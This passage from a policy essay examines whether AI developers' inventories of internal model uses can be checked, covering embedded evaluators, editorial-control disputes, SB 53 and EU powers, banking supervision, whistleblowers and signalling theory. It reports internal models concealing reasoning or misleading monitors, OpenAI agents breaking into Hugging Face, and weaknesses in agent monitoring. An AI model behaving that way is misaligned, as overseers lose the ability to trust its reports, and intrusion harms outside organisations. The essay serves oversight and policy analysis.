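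Infobae reports that Anthropic redacted from public view most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions, and that METR admitted readers had to trust its judgement more than was ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

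METR therefore saw more than it had in the spring pilot but could publish a smaller share of the important information. Similarly, someone reviewing an inventory may read every grading instruction but be able to publish only a verdict.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with ongoing access to its models, records and staff. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access".

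On 18 September, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic says embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, follow the decisions that govern how models are built and deployed, and speak directly to staff. This arrangement would suit an inventory check well, because someone who follows a release decision as it happens can ask where each number came from. Anthropic added that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

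Faculty's independence is open to question. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly, though the company thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. NPR reports that Accenture also has a separate business arrangement with Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers signed a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers, a condition Accenture appears not to meet.

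Finding someone without ties to AI developers is difficult, because the people who understand these systems well enough to check them have often worked with the people who build them. Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would pay for its own part of the work. Some critics, including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, doubt that METR is independent, citing its links with Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but it has disclosed that some of its people have close personal relationships with AI company employees.

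OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table draws on the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, some researchers | Two reports, after redaction of confidential information |
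| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards success at tasks | Versions of the model from that run, samples of its work, monitoring records | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for misalignment | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents, some researchers | Findings, after redaction, but no results about internal-only models |
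| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These are serious assessments, but the assessors can see far less than an employee can. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and she thought only two of the four could really talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

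Apollo Research's rules for those conversations are particularly strict. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo also cannot publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If the biologist in the earlier example told Apollo that she had stopped re-marking answers, Apollo would need her dated marks or a statement from OpenAI before it could publish this. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

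That last right is valuable because it makes a refusal informative. Apollo's terms also bar OpenAI from redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is more sceptical. It notes that OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, and in many cases approves the members of the assessment teams. OpenAI replied to such criticism that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

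Thezvi observes that none of the four assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, and checking an inventory would be that kind of task. Transluce's planned second assessment comes closest, because in early 2027 Transluce should receive information on how test results inform OpenAI's release decisions. An inventory's "decision affected" field would record the same connection.

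### The dispute over editorial control

In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control. By 8 October, Anthropic's position towards some evaluators had apparently changed.

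The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. The second measure would make developers harder to compare, since the same person could not see how two of them used models as graders.

Both companies disputed at least part of the report. Anthropic said it did not accurately describe all of its discussions. The company said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

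If Anthropic counts Faculty as a new evaluator, Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, would have less freedom to publish than METR. That may be reasonable for a few months while Anthropic and Faculty learn to work together, but a check gives outsiders only weak evidence if the developer must approve it before publication.

The first published results from embedded work at OpenAI came from a pilot with stricter terms than the company described to Reuters. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI staff accompanied them, and the devices they used never left the building. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its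 agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but only a broad summary was made public, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

The same two organisations investigated the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI first offered two days on site, but the visit grew to six days over three trips. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip, after pointing out gaps in the data. A reviewer who had accepted the first set would have unknowingly drawn conclusions from incomplete records.

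The researchers also had too much material to read. Mother Jones quotes them as saying they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

OpenAI's feedback led METR and Redwood to edit the structure, emphasis and tone of their report, though they said that nothing else important to their conclusions was lost. They also admitted worrying that the report might deter developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and said this worry affected how they wrote and redacted it. A contract that guarantees editorial independence would not remove that worry, because the developer can still decline to invite them next time.

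### Regulators and the courts

A regulator can check a disclosure without the developer's consent only if it has the legal power to get the records. Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking the law's reporting rules, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the rules' $500 million revenue threshold. The law gives the state no routine power to inspect a developer's systems, so officials would usually need a leak, an incident or a contradiction to have anything to investigate.

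California's first lawsuit over a rogue AI incident used older laws. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's consumer protection law. The suit mainly concerns the Hugging Face attack, which he called one of at least 80 incidents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of misleading consumers about its efforts to test models safely. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the complaint's reference to a "lack of transparency and misrepresentations".

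No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI says its response has been extensive and transparent, and that the state is singling it out for a problem every major developer has identified. If the state wins on the alleged misstatements, a developer that published a false inventory entry could face a similar claim under general consumer law, even if SB 53 did not apply.

The case also shows that legal powers can be slow to produce records. Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena in September. According to the complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the company had replied with a "smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and some redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*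 announced a joint demand from other states for information about the same incident.

The European Commission has stronger powers on paper. Under the EU AI Act, it can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the documents are not enough to assess compliance, it can evaluate the model, with access to source code if necessary, and appoint independent experts to help. An official who doubted an entry about a grader could ask for the grader's test results, at least for a model that the Act clearly covers. The Commission must protect trade secrets it obtains this way, so the public might learn only whether it took action.

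The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September by President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, gives no one the power to inspect. The companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but the one-page text does not specify how the reviews should work. Trump described the accord as "morally binding". It may still have had some effect, because OpenAI cited it when announcing its four assessors.

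### Auditors required by law, and the example of banking

Requiring audits by law would change the bargaining between evaluators and developers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, said companies have "all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Illinois's audits do not begin until 2028. Some members of Congress have proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models.

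A law requiring audits could still leave auditors dependent on the developer. If the developer pays for the audit and can choose among several auditors, one who asks for too many logs may lose the contract. The law would also have to specify what the audit must cover. Otherwise, a security auditor could confirm that a model's weights are protected from theft but never check whether the model grades safety tests.

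Bank supervision is a more demanding example. Banks use mathematical models to set prices, estimate losses and calculate how much capital they need, and an error in a model can hide a danger from the bank's own managers. In 2011, US regulators told banks, in guidance called SR 11-7, to keep an inventory of models in use, under development or recently retired. The inventory was supposed to cover each model's purpose, any restrictions on its use, and who had validated it and when. Regulators have since replaced SR 11-7, but their power to examine a bank comes from banking law, not from that guidance.

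An examiner can start from a figure in a bank's accounts, ask which model produced it, and check whether the bank's inventory includes that model. A check of the inventory's completeness needs this kind of search, which starts from the bank's records and looks for the matching inventory entry. The examiner can then read the model's validation report and question the staff who wrote it. The bank cannot end the examiner's access over questions it dislikes.

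The comparison is limited because bank examiners can draw on decades of experience with loans and losses, while evaluators of frontier models are still working out how to test them. Examiners' findings are also normally confidential, so customers benefit from the supervision without seeing what it found. A similar system for AI would give the public a checked inventory only if the law also required the supervisor to publish some of its results.

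### Employees

Employees can see things an outside checker may never think to ask about. The biologist knows she has stopped re-marking, and the engineer knows that a model rewrote the script. An inventory could be full of errors that dozens of people inside the company would recognise immediately.

Under SB 53, a developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a violation of that law, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with senior officers and directors every quarter. An employee with good reason to believe that a published entry was materially false could probably use these protections, since SB 53 also forbids false statements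 about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

But the law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That might include the biologist but not the engineer who maintains the script. This part of the law also does not protect disclosures to journalists or an embedded evaluator, so an employee who told Apollo Research about a missing entry could not rely on it.

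Recent dismissals may have made OpenAI's staff more cautious about approaching an assessor, even if they were justified. The company fired three safety employees who had been closely involved with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing in an outside safety collaboration. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside organisations. All three later criticised the new assessors' terms as a retreat from Altman's promise.

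Some employees talk to journalists instead. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* summarises an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that some internal models had concealed their reasoning or given misleading explanations to the people monitoring them. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The number of sources makes the general account more credible, but readers cannot check anonymous statements against any record. For an inventory, such statements are mainly useful for helping a regulator or evaluator decide where to look.

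### The public

Everyone else has only what developers, evaluators and courts publish, but they can still compare these documents. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades developers partly from public material. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The Institute could reach that judgement without access to Meta because the enforcement had become public.

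Outsiders have sometimes discovered what a developer had not disclosed. Reuters notes that companies revealed some of 2026's break-ins only after independent researchers had found them. The agents involved in those break-ins had left traces on other organisations' computers, but a model that grades safety tests runs entirely on the developer's own systems, so an outsider is very unlikely to come across it by chance.

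## Whether such a disclosure adds verifiable information

The case for publishing an inventory of safety-relevant model uses depends on four premises:

1. Outsiders do not already have the information.
2. What a developer reports depends on what is true.
3. Someone can detect a false or missing entry.
4. Someone can act on what they learn.

If all four premises hold, an inventory gives outsiders information they can verify and use. The premises are connected, because a developer that expects nobody to detect a false entry, or to do anything about one, has less reason to report accurately.

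### What outsiders already know

Specialists already assume that every large developer uses models to grade tests and monitor agents. Anthropic has published specific examples, and METR has seen more inside four companies. An inventory could therefore take hundreds of hours of staff time and only confirm that assumption.

But readers cannot use a guess about the industry to connect a particular model to a particular decision. For example, they cannot tell from the Opus 4.6 system card which findings depended on code that the model had repaired. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that regulators learn about failures from incident reports but not about the normal operations that came before, so they have no baseline for judging what is unusual. The premise that disclosure adds verifiable information is sound for this kind of detail, though readers would learn less from Anthropic's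 inventory than from one by a company that has disclosed almost nothing.

### Why an unchecked claim may carry little information

Developers can easily write "a human reviews the grader's output", and regulators like to read it. If developers write it whether or not it is true, the sentence is uninformative.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies this problem with a model in which a sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message about it. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In the model's solution, the sender deliberately reveals only which range the truth lies in. The message tells the receiver more when the two parties want similar things.

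In a simple example, a developer re-marks some share of its grader's answers, and a regulator considers every share from 0% to 100% equally likely. The regulator wants to trust the test in proportion to the true share, but the developer wants the trust that a share 10 percentage points higher would earn. The developer cannot credibly report an exact figure, because if the regulator believed a report of 40%, a developer that had re-marked 30% would also report 40%.

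The developer can credibly choose between two reports, "under 30%" and "30% or more". The regulator responds to each with the average of its range, which is 15 or 65 points of trust. A developer that re-marks exactly 30% wants 40 points, so both responses are 25 points off and it has no preference. Any developer below 30% prefers the lower report and any developer above it prefers the higher one, so developers on both sides report honestly. If the developer wants 25 or more points of extra trust, no such dividing line exists and the regulator learns nothing from the report.

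Nobody has measured how much a frontier developer's wishes differ from a regulator's. The developer does not want to release a dangerous model by mistake, so the two may want nearly the same thing on many entries. The conflict is probably greatest shortly before a launch, when honestly reporting a weak check could delay it.

The model is also too pessimistic in assuming that senders lose nothing by lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) assumes instead that a bigger lie leaves the sender worse off, which could be because of random audits with penalties, the work of falsifying records, or a dislike of lying. In the equilibria it studies, almost every sender still exaggerates. Receivers know this and discount what they read, so a sender who told the truth would seem worse than it was. Receivers can work out a weak sender's true position from its claim, but strong senders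 are hard to tell apart because they all make claims at the top of the scale.

For an inventory, this would mean that readers could tell when a developer's human checks were poor, but not whether they were good or excellent. Reports come closer to the truth as developers stand to lose more by lying, while more developers make the same inflated claim when they have little to lose. So the second premise can be partly true, and how far it holds depends largely on how much a developer loses if it is caught.

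### When silence is informative

Economists reached a much more hopeful result for statements that readers can check. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller may say nothing or be vague but cannot lie, because the buyer will count the apples later.

If the seller says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by disclosing the true number, even when it is low.

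Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, found the same pattern in a "persuasion game", in which a salesman or a regulated firm chooses which facts to show a decision-maker. The decision-maker assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman or firm discloses everything. If this worked for frontier developers, a voluntary inventory would be enough, because a company that left out its biology grader would look worse than one that listed the grader and admitted nobody checked it.

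Several of the assumptions fail here. A developer can lie, and at present an outsider usually cannot "count the apples" afterwards. Grossman's buyers know that the seller knows what is in the box, but a developer may not know that an engineer used a model to rewrite a script, so its silence could mean ignorance. Silence could also protect a trade secret, whereas the basic theory assumes that disclosure costs the seller nothing.

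The most important assumption, which Milgrom acknowledged, is that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Readers of an inventory cannot do this because they do not know how many uses there are. They can be suspicious of an empty field in an entry they can see, but not of a particular entry they do not know is missing. This is a good reason to use a form with fixed questions, which makes some omissions visible.

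Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the facts, in which case the salesman shows the most favourable ones. If a developer had 200 uses to report and published a summary of the 20 "most important", readers should expect it to have picked the 20 best-run uses, unless someone else made the selection.

Grossman assumes that the seller never deals with the buyer again, which makes credible disclosure harder to achieve than it would be for an AI developer. A developer would publish an inventory every quarter and could lose credibility for years over one false entry.

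Grossman also suggested a remedy for facts that are too hard to verify. A car buyer cannot easily inspect how well a car is built but can see when it breaks down, so a warranty against breakdowns can take the place of proof of quality. A developer could similarly promise to rerun a test and publish the result if outside biologists disagreed with more than 5% of the grader's marks. A developer with a bad grader would be more likely to have to do this than one with a good grader. Someone would still have to do the outside marking. Waiting for a real disaster to expose a bad grader would be a poor substitute, because disasters are rare and come too late.

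### How much a check adds

A hypothetical example shows how much difference verification can make. Before reading an inventory, an outsider thinks there is a 70% chance that a developer's staff really review a grader's output. A developer whose staff review the output claims so 95% of the time, because staff occasionally forget to fill in the field. A developer whose staff don't review it still claims they do 80% of the time.

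By Bayes' rule, the probability that a claimed review takes place is

(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.80) = 0.665 / 0.905, or about 73%.

The claim barely changes the outsider's belief, because developers usually make it whether or not they have the review. If an auditor checks the claims, exposes three in four false ones and never rejects a true one, the chance that a developer without the review makes the claim without being caught falls from 80% to 20%. The table shows the result for 1,000 hypothetical developers.

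| Group | Do the review | Do not | Share that do |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Claim the review | 665 | 240 | 73% |
| Claim it and survive the check | 665 | 60 | 92% |
| Make no claim | 35 | 60 | 37% |

Most of the gain comes from the check. The last row also fits the theory of silence, because a missing claim lowers the probability much more than a claim raises it. But fewer than one in ten developers omit the claim, so readers would rarely get this information.

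How much the entry adds also depends on what the outsider already believed. If she was already 95% sure that the review took place, the claim would raise her confidence only to 96%.

Real auditors also reject some true claims. If this one rejected one in ten of them, a surviving claim would still be about 91% likely to be true. However, of the about 247 claims the auditor would reject, roughly 67, or more than a quarter, would be true. A failed check should therefore lead to a closer look before anyone imposes a penalty.

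The prospect of a check can also make unchecked entries more reliable. If it halved the rate of false claims from 80% to 40%, a claim would be about 85% likely to be true even before an audit. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Vinten and colleagues that found employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. Expecting a check might therefore also lead some developers to start doing the review they claim to do.

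The third premise therefore needs only a reasonable chance of detection. That chance exists for fields that leave dated records, if someone can access those records, but in 2026 most outside evaluators had access only on terms the developer accepted. Missing entries are much harder to detect. The premise is true of a developer that admits a well-equipped auditor, but mostly false of one that only publishes a list.

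### Whether developers have reason to mislead

Charnock and colleagues are less worried. They accept that a developer could understate its risks, but think developers have "only weak incentives to mislead" because published frameworks and reports leave a written record. If a safety claim later proves false or incomplete, regulators and others can confront the company with that record.

This argument depends on the truth coming out later, because a written record is a threat to a company only if someone eventually obtains evidence to compare it with. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that the California and New York laws require only summaries, so regulators have to accept a company's description at face value.

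The legal penalty is also small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so a 5% chance of discovery means an expected fine of $50,000, which is less than an hour's revenue for a company at the law's threshold of $500 million a year. Companies still have real reasons not to invent a review that never happened. Public disgrace or a lawsuit under other laws could do far more damage, and a large company would have to persuade several employees to join in the lie or keep quiet about it.

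They are much weaker against milder forms of misreporting. A manager may describe the written procedure without checking whether staff still follow it, or decide that a borderline use needs no entry. Neither requires a lie, so the record that Charnock and colleagues rely on would contain no clear falsehood. Their argument is persuasive for deliberate false statements about important uses, but it gives readers little reason to trust that an inventory is complete.

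### Whether anyone can act

Readers might believe an entry and still be unable to act on it. Suppose a developer truthfully reports that nobody checks its biology grader. Unlike a federal agency with a high-impact AI use, the developer would not have to add safeguards or stop using the grader. If the inventory came out at the end of the quarter, customers might already have been using the model for two months.

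However, people who cannot stop a release can still act on an entry. A regulator can ask for the grader's error rate. An evaluator with five days of access can spend them on the tests that had the weakest checks. Charnock and colleagues note that disclosure can also inform a company's own board and safety teams, who may know less about other departments' work than outsiders suppose. Unlike most regulators, a director who reads that nobody checks the grader can demand a change before the next launch.

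The fourth premise is true only for some readers. The public can do little except complain or choose another company's product. Officials can ask questions, but unless the law requires the company to answer, they may get only another assurance.

### What an unchecked inventory still offers

Even an unverified inventory records what the developer said on a particular date. Officials who allege that a company misled the public need a statement that they can prove wrong. If a developer wrote in February that a biologist re-marked 50 of every 1,000 answers, and a court obtained her records in October, the court could compare them with the entry. Without the entry, the company could argue that it had never promised a particular level of checking.

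Outsiders could also compare companies. If one developer reported re-marking 20% of its grader's answers and another reported 1%, a regulator could ask the second why 1% was enough. Both figures might be exaggerated, but the second developer would have to defend its own. Charnock and colleagues hope that companies will compete to appear "best in class". That competition could improve practice, but if nobody checks the entries, it might improve only their wording.

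The most practical benefit is that a later auditor has a list to sample from. Suppose an inventory has 80 entries and 16 of them are false. An auditor who picks ten at random has about a 91% chance of including at least one false entry. If the developer had disclosed only a few general paragraphs about internal use, the auditor would have to spend much of the visit finding out what to check. However, sampling entries would not reveal uses missing from the inventory.

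These benefits are larger when entries are specific. "A human is in the loop" is hard to prove wrong, whereas "a biologist re-marks 50 of every 1,000 answers on each snapshot" is false if she skips one. Grossman similarly argued that nobody can verify a doctor's claim to be the best in the world at treating ulcers, because it is not detailed enough to test.

### How an inventory could mislead

Developers could fill in the fields without giving much information. US agencies have done this; the Department of Justice, for example, gave the same sentence for all 32 uses in one category. Developers' models could write a fluent, slightly different answer for each entry, so readers could not identify boilerplate by counting duplicates.

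A careful-looking list may also reassure people more than it should. In the probability example, a reader who mistook an unchecked claim for a checked one would think the chance that no review took place was about 8%, when it was about 27%. Officials with limited time might then focus their questions on companies that had published nothing, even if one of those companies had better checks.

Clear labelling would reduce this danger. Each entry could state whether anyone outside the company had checked it and, if so, who, when, and which fields they checked. An entry marked "not independently checked" would look less impressive, but readers could give it the right weight.

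Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that developers may treat a proposed standard as "a ceiling rather than a floor". A company that had been re-marking 20% of answers might learn that its rivals re-marked 5% and cut its own checks to match. It might also stop volunteering facts that the form did not require, such as Anthropic's admission that its staff worked on evaluation code under time pressure. Charnock and colleagues stress in response that their list of questions is incomplete and should grow. That is sensible, but a company under commercial pressure has little reason to answer questions before they are added to the list. An open field for known weaknesses might help, especially if auditors later compared the company's entries with its internal critiques.

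### What publication adds to confidential reports

California's law already requires confidential summaries of risk from internal use, and New York's will from January 2027. Lawmakers could require an inventory on the same terms. Regulators would then see more than any public version could safely include, so publishing anything would need a separate justification.

Part of that argument comes from economic theory. *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2008) extends Crawford and Sobel's model to a sender with two receivers. It identifies cases in which the sender can communicate credibly in public but not in private. The sender can convey more by using both channels than by using either alone, because public statements commit the sender while private ones allow flexibility.

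Making a disclosure public reduces a developer's incentive to exaggerate only when its audiences want to hear different things. For example, a developer may want investors to believe that its models do nearly all the work and regulators to believe that people check nearly everything. It could tell each group so privately, but a public claim that pleases one may worry the other. Investors and regulators would both be glad to hear that a safety test was reliable, so publication alone would not deter the developer from exaggerating the test's reliability.

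Once a disclosure is published, anyone with access to the confidential version can also compare the two, as METR did with Anthropic's August risk report. A regulator could do the same with an inventory and ask for a correction.

The strongest reason to publish is that many people who could recognise a false entry will never see a confidential report. A biologist who has stopped re-marking answers, for example, cannot contradict a statement that the company's lawyers sent privately to a state office. Former employees, contractors and outside evaluators are in the same position. The public version should therefore include the details that these people could recognise as false, including who checks a model's work, how much of it they check, and when they last did so.
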